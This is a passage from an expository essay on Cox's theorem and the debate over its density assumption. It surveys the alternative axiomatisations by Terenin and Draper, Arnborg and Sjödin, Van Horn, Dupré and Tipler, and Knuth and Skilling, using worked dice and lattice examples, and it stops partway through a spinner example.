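The logician Jeff Paris had already seen that Cox's proof needed more. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994) he gave what Halpern calls the one correct and rigorous proof he knows of that states all its hypotheses clearly. Besides the existence of F and S, it assumes five things, which Halpern labels Par1 to Par5:

1. **Par1.** Plausibilities lie between 0 and 1.
2. **Par2.** Impossible statements have plausibility 0 and certain ones have 1.
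3. **Par3.** S is decreasing.
4. **Par4.** F is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each argument when both are above 0.
5. **Par5.** Take any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error. Some chain of four statements, each implied by the next, has three successive conditional plausibilities that fall within the margin of the three numbers.

Halpern finds the first four assumptions reasonable for anyone who accepts that plausibilities are real numbers. Par5, the density assumption, closes the gap in the proof for both F and S.

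No finite domain satisfies Par5. On one roll of a fair die, every conditional plausibility is a fraction with a denominator of six or less. None lies between 2/5 and 1/2, so no step in any chain has a plausibility within 0.01 of 0.45. A die with more faces has smaller gaps, but every finite domain has some gaps because it has only finitely many pairs of statements.

The possible plausibility values can have gaps even in an infinite domain. Suppose somebody rolls a fair ten-sided die until it first shows something other than a one, and consider every statement about how many rolls this takes. The first roll ends the sequence with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.09, and so on. If we suppose that the number of rolls is in some set, the smallest number in that set has a probability of at least 0.9. Given that supposition, a statement therefore has a plausibility of at least 0.9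 if it is true of the smallest number, and at most 0.1 if it is not.

This is why Halpern thinks the problem extends beyond finite domains. He has no infinite counterexample to Aczél's theorem about OR, which requires plausibilities to take every value in some range. But he points out that this requirement could mean either that each value occurs somewhere in the domain or that each value occurs on every supposition. Neither reading obviously supplies all the triples the proof needs, though he thinks the second might. Aczél told Halpern in 1996 that he knew of the problem. By 1975, Aczél was using a stronger condition that explicitly rules out finite domains.

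### What Cox had assumed

Halpern at first wrote that Cox, like several later authors, had seen no need to check that the equation holds for all values. Paul Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had assumed that it does, so the counterexample does not apply to his theorem. In a mailing list post, *Cox's Theorem*, Snow (1999) located the assumption just after the associativity equation in Cox's 1946 article.

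Halpern (1999) replied in *Re: Cox's Theorem* that he was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right about the 1946 article, but he thought this made no difference to his own results or to what they meant. *The Cox Theorem*, a 2006 paper, still cites the counterexample as proof that Cox's step was a logical mistake.

Cox's theorem of 1946 therefore applies to finite domains, but only with a premise that finite domains cannot support. In his second paper Halpern argues that stating this assumption makes the theorem, if anything, less persuasive. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives becomes multiplication once its values are rescaled, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility, so assuming associativity for all numbers means assuming most of the product rule. Cox's equations for S need the same kind of assumption. The only reason Halpern can find for such assumptions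 is that the equations provably hold for some of the values that occur.

By 1978, Cox had dropped the assumption from his argument. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, explains that Cox no longer needed it because he now treated the rules of probability as relations among variables, and stated what range of values a degree of belief could take and how densely those values filled it. Snow also complained that Cox's followers had turned his work into a law requiring everyone to represent their beliefs by a single probability distribution. Van Horn replied on the list that ideas must be judged on their own merits, whatever Cox believed. Halpern (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, agreed completely. He called himself "a fan of probability" but was not convinced by this argument for it, and he asked anyone who uses the argument to list its assumptions.

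### Van Horn's demand for a general logic

Van Horn uses density differently. He wants a logic of plausible inference to serve every subject, as ordinary logic does. Mathematics would have made little progress, he says, if every new subject had needed new rules of logic. A logic this general should at least handle three unrelated propositions with any plausibilities. His universality requirement is slightly weaker. It requires a dense set of permitted values between impossibility and certainty, such as the fractions. For any three of these values, there must be a state of information in which a proposition A has the first value, B has the second supposing A is true, and C has the third supposing A and B are both true.

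Van Horn also disputes that one finite domain has only finitely many plausibilities. In Paris's condition, the propositions vary while the background information stays fixed, but Van Horn lets the background information vary as well. For example, suppose a six-sided die may be loaded in any way. Although the die has only six faces, a suitable loading gives any three values to the plausibilities of "above three", of "above four" given "above three", and of "six" given "above four".

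Van Horn quotes a similar argument from Snow's 1998 paper. People often take a probability from the world or from a model of it, and cannot know its value in advance. For example, the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour depends on its half-life, which could be any value in a continuous range before somebody measures it.

In another example, which does not rely on physical chances, we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle of known width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle becomes taller relative to its width. If plausibility is proportional to length, it approaches 1/2, not certainty as Van Horn says, because the sloping side of a very tall triangle is nearly as long as the vertical one. The example still works, because the plausibility of the statement's denial covers the values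 from 1/2 to 1.

### Can a reasoner ignore domains it never uses?

Halpern considers two ways of bringing a finite domain under Paris's theorem. One is to add tosses of a fair coin to the domain. With enough tosses, some statement about them has a probability close to any chosen value. For example, three tosses have eight equally probable outcomes, so the statement that one of three particular outcomes occurs has probability 3/8. Leonard Savage used a similar device in his theory of preferences. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) remarks that the density assumption excludes something as simple as one coin toss, and describes a proposal to consider the same experiment repeated indefinitely. Halpern objects that adding coins requires people to have beliefs about events they never wanted to consider, and that these beliefs must obey the same axioms.

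The other way to repair the theorem is to require the same F and S for a whole family of domains, each of which can be finite, and density only across the family. Halpern calls this perhaps the most reasonable addition, because a plausibility of 1/2 ought to mean the same strength of belief whatever the subject. He thinks Jaynes assumed it implicitly, since Jaynes worked with finite problems and accepted infinite ones only as limits of finite ones. So Halpern and Van Horn disagree more about whether a reasoner has to accept the repair than about what would repair the theorem.

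Suppose someone who uses Bel₀ for the twelve faces then meets a loaded six-sided die. The plausibility of "above three" is 11/19, that of "above four" given "above three" is 5/11, and that of "six" given "above four" is 3/5. With the same F, one grouping gives "six" a plausibility of (3 − δ)/19 and the other gives 3/19, a contradiction that never arose among the twelve faces. Adding coins to the original twelve faces does not help either. No extension of Bel₀ can satisfy all of Paris's conditions, because Bel₀ would then be isomorphic to probability, which Halpern's theorem rules out.

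This gives people a reason to care about other domains if they might have to reason about them or might learn something new about their own. The reason doesn't apply to a device that will only ever judge the twelve faces on the same background information. Such a device satisfies Jaynes's demand that every route to a conclusion give the same result, because it never has to follow the chain of reasoning that would expose the conflict. One can object that its rule would fail in other domains, but its designer can answer that it will never face them, or that it would use a different F if it did.

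Halpern also objects that every version of the theorem he knows of excludes a notion of belief with only finitely many gradations. Van Horn replies that Halpern does not say why anyone would want one. A possible reason is that people can distinguish only a limited number of degrees of confidence. But a finite scale is a problem even without the density assumption. Suppose two unrelated statements are both at the lowest level above impossibility. If F is strictly increasing, their conjunction must be less plausible than either alone, yet still possible, and the scale has no level for it. For example, on a scale made for one roll of a fair die, the lowest level above impossibility is 1/6, but a second roll requires 1/36.

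## Can different axioms close the gap?

The density assumption excludes every finite domain, even a pair of fair dice. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) complain that most proofs of Cox's theorem fail to cover this case. They and several others have tried to replace density, and often smoothness too, with assumptions that are easier to believe. A finite domain still lacks the values that Cox's proof needs, so each new set of axioms must either supply them another way or allow a proof that doesn't use Cox's equations.

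### Repeating the experiment

Terenin and Draper keep Cox's real numbers and his functions F and S, and add two axioms. The first applies to sequences of statements in which each implies the next, such as "a six comes by the first roll", "a six comes by the second roll" and so on. Their plausibilities must never fall, and must approach the plausibility of the limiting statement, "a six comes eventually". Under the second, if the axioms hold for an experiment, they must also hold for two independent runs of it, and the plausibility of A on the first run and B on the second must be F applied to their separate plausibilities.

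Repeating an experiment first allows new combinations of existing plausibilities. One roll of a die cannot produce the triple x = y = z = 1/2, but three rolls can, because "even" has plausibility 1/2 on each roll whatever the others show. Both sides of the associativity equation then give the plausibility that all three rolls are even, so they must be equal. The same argument works for any three plausibilities in the original experiment.

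This is enough to exclude Halpern's twelve-sided die. Suppose that in three rolls, the first is 7, 8 or 9, the second is 1, 2 or 3, and the third is 1 or 2. Then "the first is 7 or 8" has plausibility 11/19, "the second is 1 or 2" has 5/11, and "the third is 1" has 3/5. These are the three values for which Halpern's F is not associative.

Repetition also creates new values. The probability of ten even rolls in a row is 1/1024, so ten rolls are not all even with probability 1023/1024. The probability that this happens in every one of k batches of ten rolls is (1023/1024)^k, which falls from 1 towards 0 in steps of less than 0.001 as k increases. For 817 batches it is 0.4501, although a single roll has no plausibility within 0.01 of 0.45. Terenin and Draper's general proof uses the same method. Repeating an uncertain statement gives values close to impossibility, S turns these into values close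 to certainty, and combining those gives values throughout the range. Density is therefore proved instead of assumed, and Aczél's result gives the product rule.

Their axioms also give countable additivity, which extends the sum rule to an infinite list of mutually exclusive statements. For example, if you roll a fair die repeatedly, the first six comes on roll one with probability 1/6, on roll two with probability 5/36, on roll three with probability 25/216, and so on. The ordinary sum rule adds the first n of these to give the probability of a six by roll n. The axiom about growing sequences implies that, as n grows, these sums approach the probability that a six eventually comes. That probability is therefore the infinite sum, which equals 1.

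The axiom is very close to its conclusion, because once the ordinary sum rule holds, countable additivity is equivalent to a limit condition of this kind. Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, describe a distribution that violates it. Every whole number from 1 to N is equally probable. As N grows without limit, the probability of each number goes to 0, but the probability of getting some number stays at 1. Anyone who wants to allow such a distribution has to reject the axiom. Terenin and Draper acknowledge the controversy, but argue that the proof needs some form of continuity anyway.

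The proof relies more heavily on the repetition axiom. This axiom requires only that one can imagine an independent copy of the experiment without contradiction. Real repetitions need not be independent, and for a die with unknown loading they are not, since early rolls are evidence about later ones. An independent copy is easy to imagine for dice, but the policeman outside the jeweller's shop would need a plausibility for two unconnected masked men both being dishonest. Halpern's objection to adding coin tosses also applies, because people must again have beliefs about events they never wanted to consider. The axiom is easier to accept than extra coins in one respect, because it introduces no new kind of event. Terenin and Draper find it interesting that repeated events, which are central to the frequentist view of probability, can replace much more abstract assumptions.

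### The statements a repeated experiment allows

*The universal logic of repeated experiments*, by Sergio Grillo, is about which statements one can make once an experiment is repeated. When a die is rolled twice, a statement such as "even on the first roll and above three on the second" puts a separate condition on each roll. Every statement about the two rolls can be made by joining statements of this kind with OR. For example, "both rolls show the same number" joins six of them, one for each number.

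Grillo extends this to experiments whose statements need not obey the distributive law, under which "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". The main examples come from quantum physics. For any number of repetitions, including infinitely many, he constructs a universal system of statements, meaning that any other suitable system results from treating some of its statements as equivalent. He also proves that the new system obeys the distributive law exactly when the original one does.

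The construction assigns no plausibilities, so it does not repair Cox's theorem. It supplies the statements that a repetition axiom would need outside classical logic, and Grillo leaves the matching version of Cox's axioms to future work. He claims less for repetition than Terenin and Draper do, writing only that density has "a greater chance" of holding because the repeated experiment has infinitely many events. An infinite domain can still have gaps between its plausibilities, which Terenin and Draper fill by also requiring F to combine independent runs.

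### Refinability and infinitely small probabilities

Arnborg and Sjödin use a condition called refinability, which they consider weaker than density and better motivated. If some statement in the domain has plausibility p, then for any statement A that is not impossible, one must be able to introduce a new subcase of A that has plausibility p given A. For example, "even" has plausibility 1/2 on a fair die, so one must be able to introduce a subcase of "six" that has plausibility 1/2 given that the roll is a six. They argue that whatever reasoning led to p in one place could lead to p in another.

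Refinability only lets existing plausibility values be assigned to new statements. This is enough to exclude Halpern's measure, because one can build a chain of statements with the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Together with Cox-like assumptions about AND, OR and NOT, refinability implies that plausibilities are isomorphic to probability if there are finitely many plausibility values. Arnborg and Sjödin were surprised to find that this implication fails for infinitely many values, even if all are real numbers.

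A coin that can land on its edge shows how this is possible. Suppose heads has probability 1/2 and the edge has an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Then heads on all of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which is greater than ε for every n. Finite numbers of tosses produce only countably many different values, so they can all be relabelled with ordinary real numbers in the same order. But no regrading turns these labels into ordinary probabilities, because the probability of n heads would have to shrink towards zero as n grows, leaving no positive number for the edge.

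Arnborg and Sjödin accept such cases. They drop the requirement that plausibilities be real numbers, and assume instead that the rules for AND, OR and NOT give a plausibility for every permitted combination of values. They prove that the plausibilities fit into an ordered field, a number system with the usual arithmetic and ordering. This field may contain infinitesimals. In it, the rule for AND becomes multiplication, and the rule for OR becomes addition when the statements exclude each other.

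Arnborg and Sjödin call the result extended probability. Adding the Archimedean condition, that enough copies of any positive value add up to more than any other value, reduces it to ordinary probability. They regard this condition as just another way of refusing to accept infinitesimals. The condition makes no difference in a finite model, because every finite model with infinitesimals is equivalent to one with ordinary probabilities.

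The coin example is also a problem for Terenin and Draper's axioms. With a finite number of tosses, a sequence of statements can grow only finitely many times, so their continuity axiom excludes almost nothing. The relabelled plausibilities satisfy all their axioms for every finite number of tosses, yet no single regrading turns them all into probabilities.

An endless series of tosses does rule out the coin. Heads on every toss must be as implausible as a contradiction, so "the first n tosses are not all heads" must approach certainty as n grows. But it can't, because it always remains less plausible than "the first toss does not land on its edge". Terenin and Draper's theorem therefore seems to need infinitely many repetitions, even for an experiment with three outcomes.

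### Four properties of propositional logic

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does without F and S altogether. He also does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. In propositional logic, a premise X may imply a statement A, imply its denial or do neither. Van Horn wants degrees of plausibility to fill in the last case while preserving four properties of the logic:

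1. Replacing X or A with something logically equivalent does not change the plausibility of A given X. For A, the equivalence only has to hold when X is true.
2. Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of statements that do not use it.
3. Adding a premise about unrelated symbols changes nothing, provided it does not contradict itself.
4. If, given X, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

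These requirements determine every plausibility. Suppose all we know about two light bulbs is that at least one of them works. A truth assignment says which of the basic statements are true, and here there are four:

| Left bulb works | Right bulb works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | false |

Three truth assignments satisfy the premise, and the left bulb works in two of them. According to Van Horn's theorem, the probability that the left bulb works is therefore 2/3. The proof starts by removing the bulbs:

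1. Define t₁ as "both work", t₂ as "only the left works" and t₃ as "only the right works". Requirement 2 allows this.
2. Given the premise, "the left works" is equivalent to "t₁ or t₂". Requirement 1 lets us replace one with the other.
3. The premise and the three definitions are together equivalent to "exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true", plus definitions of the bulbs. The left works if t₁ or t₂ is true, and the right works if t₁ or t₃ is true. Requirement 1 lets us rewrite the premise in this form.
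4. The bulbs now appear only in their own definitions, so requirement 2 lets us delete them.

The remaining plausibility, that of "t₁ or t₂" given that exactly one of three statements is true, depends only on the numbers 2 and 3.

Requirement 3 implies that only the ratio of favourable truth assignments to all truth assignments matters. Adding the unrelated premise that exactly one of two new symbols is true turns two favourable assignments out of three into four out of six, without changing the plausibility. Requirement 4 implies that a higher ratio means greater plausibility, because a statement becomes strictly more plausible when it is true in one more case. For example, a ratio of 2/3 gives more plausibility than 3/5, since 10 cases out of 15 is one more than 9 out of 15.

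The rules of probability now come from counting. If n truth assignments satisfy X, p of these also satisfy B, and m of those also satisfy A, then the product rule is m/n = p/n × m/p. Van Horn's language has an unlimited supply of symbols, so every fraction between 0 and 1 occurs as a plausibility. The set of plausibilities is therefore dense, although density is not one of the requirements.

The proof relies most on the assumption that a single plausibility function serves every problem and uses no information except the formulas A and X. Van Horn defends this by pointing out that logic has only one implication relation, which is the same in every subject. Someone who allows each domain its own rules, as Halpern does, can still reject the assumption. The theorem also applies directly only to finite problems. Van Horn treats infinite problems as limits of finite ones, but his method does not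 yet cover all of them.

### Is indifference already built in?

Unlike Cox's theorem, Van Horn's determines the probability of each face of a die. If the premise is only that exactly one of six faces comes up, each face has probability 1/6. This is the classical definition of probability, the ratio of favourable to possible cases. Laplace required the cases to be "equally possible", which arguably made the definition circular. Van Horn thinks his theorem makes the phrase unnecessary.

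The requirements imply a principle of indifference, although it is not listed among them. Suppose the premise does not mention a statement s. Define t as "not s", so that s is equivalent to "not t". We can also read this as a definition of s, which requirement 2 lets us delete. So s is as plausible as "not t". By a similar argument, renaming a symbol makes no difference, so s is as plausible as "not s", and each has probability 1/2. A probability of 1/2 would be absurd if s meant "a meteorite will hit this house tonight" and we could use what we know about meteorites. Van Horn answers that such knowledge belongs in the premise, but he leaves open whether all background knowledge can be expressed as propositions.

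Unequal probabilities come from hidden cases. The loaded die that shows six half the time can be described by ten mutually exclusive cases, five of which produce a six while each of the others produces a different face. But whoever writes this premise gives five of the ten cases to the six because they already think its probability is 1/2. The theorem lets them calculate with the premise but gives no reason for choosing it.

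Adding detail to a premise can also change probabilities in ways that seem odd. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a ball, so "red" has probability 1/2. We then learn that if the ball is not red, it is blue or green, but not both. This splits "not red" into two cases, and the probability of red falls to 1/3. Requirement 2 doesn't prevent this, because the new information does not define "blue" or "green".

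Van Horn discusses a puzzle in which such an effect is correct. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins and one has one of each, with every coin in its own drawer. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. The other coin in that box is gold with probability 2/3, because there are four ways to arrange the other two boxes if the second box has two gold coins, and only two ways if it has one of each. Counting only the two possible contents of the second box would give 1/2. The arrangement of the other boxes is part of the problem, whereas "blue" and "green" may only be finer names for "not red". People who reject the principle of indifference for that reason will not find it more convincing when it follows from rules about definitions.

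The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected equal probabilities for all truth assignments because they make learning from experience impossible. If the premise does not connect successive rolls of a die, a six still has probability 1/6 after nine sixes in a row. Van Horn replies that the premise should contain whatever connects the rolls, such as a list of ways the die might be loaded.

Requirement 4 is disputable too. In the comments on Van Horn's blog post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a reader objected that the requirement gives every logically possible world a probability above zero, which is "a pretty strong assumption". The reply was that there is no basis for giving a world probability zero if the premise does not rule it out. That is reasonable for a finite list of cases. But when a point is chosen from a continuous line, ordinary probability theory gives every point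 probability zero, so the requirement cannot carry over unchanged.

### Plausible values for unknown numbers

Dupré and Tipler's *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (2009) gives five axioms and a proof of a few lines, without assuming continuity or density. It extends plausibility from statements to unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and assigns each number a "plausible value" given the information assumed. Each statement is represented by an unknown number, its indicator, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The statement's plausibility is the plausible value of its indicator.

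The first axiom says what kind of objects unknown numbers are: one can add and multiply them, and they include all the ordinary real numbers. Another requires plausible values to respect order, so that if x is certain to be no greater than y, its plausible value is no greater either. An axiom about sums is unnecessary for Cox's theorem. The remaining two do most of the work:

- Strong rescaling: the plausible value of ax + b is a times the plausible value of x, plus b, for any real numbers a and b.
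- Cox's axiom: for fixed B and C, the plausible value of x times the indicator of B, given C, depends only on the plausible value of x given B and C.

Strong rescaling is natural for temperature. If the plausible value for tomorrow is 10 degrees Celsius, the plausible value in Fahrenheit should be 50. With a = 0, strong rescaling also implies that a known number is its own plausible value. The indicator of "not A" is 1 minus the indicator of A, so setting a = −1 and b = 1 gives the sum rule for A and "not A".

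The fair die also illustrates the argument for the product rule, with "even" as A and "greater than three" as B. Given B, the indicator of A has plausible value 2/3, and so does the known number 2/3. By Cox's axiom, the two must still have the same plausible value after each is multiplied by the indicator of B. For the known number, strong rescaling gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The product of the two indicators is the indicator of "even and greater than three", so that proposition has plausibility 1/3, which is the plausibility of A given B times the plausibility of B. The same argument works for any A and B.

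Here the real numbers replace the repetitions that Terenin and Draper use, because every plausibility can be compared with a known number. This works even if the domain contains only one coin toss. It also excludes Halpern's measure, which gives (3 − δ)/19 where the product rule requires exactly 5/19 × 3/5 = 3/19. In their 2006 preprint, *The Cox Theorem*, Dupré and Tipler call Halpern's way of joining his slightly different distributions unnatural. They argue that plausibility should be like a point on a line between "false" and "true", whose position does not depend on the numbers at the ends.

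In *Foundations of Inference* (2010), the preprint of their own derivation, Knuth and Skilling complain that Dupré and Tipler assume additive or multiplicative behaviour from the start. This is plainly true of the sum rule for A and "not A", which is a special case of strong rescaling. The product rule also needs Cox's axiom, but the multiplication comes from strong rescaling. Dupré and Tipler consider the simplicity of their proof a virtue and think the proof of Cox's theorem ought to be trivial.

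But their theorem proves less than Cox's about other scales. Under Cox's theorem, the squares of probabilities count as probability on another scale. Strong rescaling rules them out. If "even" and "odd" are equally likely, squaring gives each a plausibility of 1/4, but strong rescaling requires "odd" to have 3/4 when "even" has 1/4.

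## How do Knuth and Skilling derive probability from order and symmetry?

Knuth and Skilling wanted to prove the sum and product rules without assuming addition or multiplication, and without Cox's assumption that the functions are smooth. They begin with how statements imply one another, give each statement a number, and ask which rules for combining the numbers are consistent with those implications.

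The approach goes back to Knuth's 2003 paper *Deriving Laws from Ordering Relations*. Cox had derived the sum rule from the properties of NOT. Following the physicist Ariel Caticha, Knuth derived it from OR, using the fact that "(A or B) or C" is the same statement as "A or (B or C)". This leads to the same associativity equation that Cox found for AND. Both that paper and *Measuring on Lattices* (2009) take the equation's solution from Aczél, whose theorem assumes continuity. The 2003 derivation of the product rule also differentiated an unknown function twice. In 2012, *Foundations of Inference* replaced these steps with a proof that needs neither continuity nor derivatives.

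### A lattice with three atoms

Knuth's 2003 paper borrows an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which somebody may have stolen the Queen of Hearts' tarts. Either Alice stole them, the Knave of Hearts stole them, or no one did. These three statements are the atoms, and OR builds the others from them:

- At the top is "Alice, the Knave or no one", which is certain.
- Below it are "Alice or the Knave", "Alice or no one" and "the Knave or no one".
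- Below those are the three atoms.
- At the bottom is the contradiction, which contains no atoms.

Each statement implies every statement that contains all its atoms, so "Alice" implies "Alice or the Knave", which implies the statement at the top. Ordered this way, the statements form a Boolean lattice. N atoms give 2ᴺ statements, so there are 8 for the tarts and 64 for one roll of a die. Each statement also corresponds to the set of possibilities it leaves open, so the lattice covers both Kolmogorov's sets and Cox's statements.

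A valuation gives each statement a real number, and a statement must get a higher number than any other statement that implies it. "Alice or the Knave" therefore has a higher value than "Alice". Valuations also rank "Alice" against "the Knave", although neither statement implies the other, because any two real numbers can be compared.

### Six symmetries and six axioms

The axioms use three unknown operations. If x and y exclude each other, ⊕ gives the value of "x or y" from the values of x and y. The operation ⊗ does the same for two statements from unrelated problems, such as "Alice stole the tarts" and "the die shows a six". The third, ⊙, combines successive steps in a chain of implications. Each symmetry of the statements leads to an axiom about their values:

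| | Symmetry | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A statement ranks above any other that implies it | x > 0 |
| 1 | Joining the same statement to two others keeps their order | If x < y, then x ⊕ z < y ⊕ z and z ⊕ x < z ⊕ y |
| 2 | Grouping does not matter in OR | (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) |
| 3 | An unrelated statement can be attached before or after OR | (x ⊗ t) ⊕ (y ⊗ t) = (x ⊕ y) ⊗ t |
| 4 | Grouping does not matter for unrelated problems | (u ⊗ v) ⊗ w = u ⊗ (v ⊗ w) |
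| 5 | Grouping does not matter along a chain | (α ⊙ β) ⊙ γ = α ⊙ (β ⊙ γ) |

Axiom 1 is stronger than the symmetry behind it. In the lattice, order means implication, but the axiom applies to the order of the numbers, which also ranks statements that do not imply each other. Suppose the evidence suggests that somebody stole the tarts, but not who. One might assign 1 to "Alice", 1 to "the Knave", 2 to "no one", 5 to "Alice or the Knave", 3 to each of the other two pairs, and 6 to the certain statement. These values respect every implication in the lattice but break axiom 1, because "Alice" ranks below "no one", while "Alice or the Knave" ranks above "no one or the Knave". The axiom therefore restricts how evidence can support statements, and this restriction does not follow from the lattice.

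### Building a scale from copies of an atom

Appendix A of *Foundations of Inference* proves from axioms 1 and 2 that ⊕ is addition, up to regrading. The proof allows arbitrarily many atoms, and any number of them may have the same value.

The proof starts with copies of one atom, meaning mutually exclusive statements that all have the value a. Each further copy raises the combined value, but by an arbitrary amount. One, two and three copies might have the values a, 8a and 27a, for example. Regrading can change anything except the order, so Knuth and Skilling relabel these values as a, 2a and 3a. On this scale ⊕ is already addition for these copies, since joining two copies to three makes five.

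Knuth and Skilling next place a new type of atom, d, on the scale. If a has the value 1, and three copies of d have exactly the same value as five copies of a, then d gets the value 5/3. A single copy of d must lie between 1 and 2, because three copies have the value 5. By axiom 1, three copies would be at or below 3 if one copy were at or below 1, and at or above 6 if one copy were at or above 2.

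An example in the preprint of *Foundations of Inference* illustrates why comparisons of different sizes cannot contradict each other. Suppose two copies of d rank no higher than three copies of a, which suggests that d's value is at most 1.5 times a's, and three copies of d rank at least as high as five copies of a, which suggests that it is at least 1.67 times a's. Applying the first comparison three times puts six copies of d no higher than nine copies of a. Applying the second twice puts six copies of d at least as high as ten copies of a. Nine copies of a would then rank at least as high as ten, which is impossible.

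In the paper's longest example, three types of atom already have the values a = 1, b = √2 and c = √3. Combinations of these atoms make a fine set of marks for measuring a fourth type, d:

| Copies of d | Rank above | Rank below | Value of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a = 2.0000 | a + b = 2.4142 | 2.0000 to 2.4142 |
| 2 | a + 2c = 4.4641 | 2b + c = 4.5605 | 2.2321 to 2.2802 |
| 3 | a + 4b = 6.6569 | 5a + c = 6.7321 | 2.2190 to 2.2440 |
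| 10 | 14a + b + 4c = 22.3424 | 9a + 7b + 2c = 22.3636 | 2.2342 to 2.2364 |

Nine copies rank above 8a + 7c, which raises the lower limit to 2.2360. (Knuth and Skilling give 2.2372 as the upper limit for up to ten copies, but their figures for ten copies give a tighter limit of 2.2364.) With up to a thousand copies, the limits fix the value, √5, to ten decimal places (2.2360679775).

The comparisons determine only the order, so each multiple of d could still go anywhere in its interval. But the evenly spaced values d, 2d, 3d and so on always fit, because every lower limit on the value of one copy is below every upper limit. The same argument works when copies of d are joined to other atoms, so r copies of a with u copies of d have the value ra + ud. Adding one type at a time extends this to any number of types. Taking one atom of each of two types gives

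x ⊕ y = x + y,

which is the sum rule for statements that exclude each other. The proof also yields commutativity, x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, which is not among the axioms. If the values are to keep adding, the only remaining freedom is to multiply them all by the same positive number.

### Rules that break one axiom

To show that the theorem needs both halves of axiom 1 as well as axiom 2, Knuth and Skilling give a rule that breaks each one while satisfying the other two:

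- **Order when z comes second.** Let x ⊕ y be the whole part of x plus all of y. Then 0.5 ⊕ 1 is 1, but 1 ⊕ 0.5 is 1.5.
- **Order when z comes first.** Let x ⊕ y be all of x plus the whole part of y, which gives the same two results in reverse.
- **Associativity.** Let x ⊕ y = x² + y². This rule is continuous and commutative, and it keeps order for positive values. But (1 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 2 is 8, while 1 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 2) is 26.

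No regrading turns any of these into addition. The first two matter less for inference because "x or y" is the same statement as "y or x", so either half of axiom 1 implies the other.

The order in axiom 1 has to be strict to rule out combining two values by taking the larger, as possibility theory does for OR. That operation is associative and commutative, but it can erase the difference between two values. If "Alice" has the value 1, "no one" 2 and "the Knave" 3, then joining "the Knave" to either "Alice" or "no one" gives 3.

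In the preprint of *Foundations of Inference*, Knuth and Skilling were reluctant to demand so much. They required only that joining z never reverse an order and that joining anything to x make it larger. They pointed out that in practical measurement a large quantity can hide a small difference, which the published axiom 1 does not allow.

### Probability as the value of a pair

So far each statement has a single value, and the certain statement can have any positive value. A probability also depends on what one takes as given, so Knuth and Skilling assign a number p(x|t) to a pair of statements. At first, they require x to imply t. Knuth's 2009 paper called such a function a bi-valuation. For each fixed t it must satisfy axioms 1 and 2, so the sum rule holds whatever t is. The remaining step is to find how probabilities given different statements are related.

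Let x be "six", y "even" and z "a number from one to six". Each implies the next, and ⊙ gives p(x|z) from p(x|y) and p(y|z). Chains with three steps lead to axiom 5. By the theorem in Appendix A, there must be some scale on which ⊙ is addition. It can't be the scale of p itself, because the sum rule has already fixed that scale except for a constant factor. Knuth and Skilling prove that the two requirements fit together only if the quantity that adds along the chain is the logarithm of p. The values of p therefore multiply, and with a suitable choice of constant,

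p(x|z) = p(x|y) × p(y|z).

For the fair die, this gives 1/6 = 1/3 × 1/2. Axioms 3 and 4 imply, by a similar argument, that the values of statements from unrelated problems are multiplied when the statements are combined.

As in Cox's proof, this rule gives certainty the value 1. It also extends to statements that do not form a chain. For any a, b and c, the statement "a and b and c" implies "b and c", which implies c. Given c, "b and c" is equivalent to b, so the chain rule for these three statements becomes the usual product rule.

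All these rules follow from one formula. If m(x) is the value of x in the original lattice, then

p(x|t) = m(x and t) / m(t).

If "Alice" has the value 1, "the Knave" 4 and "no one" 5, the probability that the Knave stole the tarts is 4/10. Given that somebody stole them, it is 4/5. Knuth and Skilling remark that this ratio is essentially the old frequentist definition of probability, successes divided by trials, except that m need not count anything, so the formula also works for events that happen only once.

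Knuth's 2003 paper cites a theorem by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota that one can choose the values of the atoms freely and that these values determine all the others. The values 1, 4 and 5 do not come from the lattice, just as the probabilities for a die do not come from Cox's theorem.

### What the proof saves, and what it still needs

The proof does not use NOT, so it applies where NOT has no meaning. In an example from *Measuring on Lattices*, a bridge has a left side, a right side and a span that rests on both. The possible stages of construction are the left side alone, the right side alone, both sides, and the whole bridge. No stage contains everything except the left side, because the span would fall down. Cox's function S would have nothing to act on, but a sum rule still makes sense. For example, the cost of both sides can be the cost of the left side plus the cost of the right.

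Knuth and Skilling also assume neither continuity nor differentiability. As an example of a regrading that is discontinuous everywhere, they write each value in binary and then read the digits in base three. For instance, 5⅜ is 101.011 in binary, which becomes 10 + 4/27 when read in base three. This preserves the order, and anyone can recover ordinary addition by converting back. They think continuity could not matter in practice, since checking for it would take infinite information, and they say that assuming it would have been harmless.

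The proof still requires each value to be one real number, and the values of x and y to determine the value of "x or y". It also needs more atoms than a problem may contain. A spinner with five sectors shows why. Give the sectors a, b, c, d and e the values 1.1, 2, 3.1, 4.1 and 6, and give each statement the sum of its sectors' values, with one exception. "B or e" should have 8, and "a, c or d" should have 8.3, but let these two statements trade values. No statement about the spinner can be joined to both of them, since together they use up all five sectors. Order and associativity therefore hold for everything one can say about the spinner. But consider four comparisons:

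- "d" (4.1) ranks below "a or c" (4.2).
- "b or c" (5.1) ranks below "a or d" (5.2).
- "a or e" (7.1) ranks below "c or d" (7.2).
- "a, c or d" (now 8) ranks below "b or e" (now 8.3).

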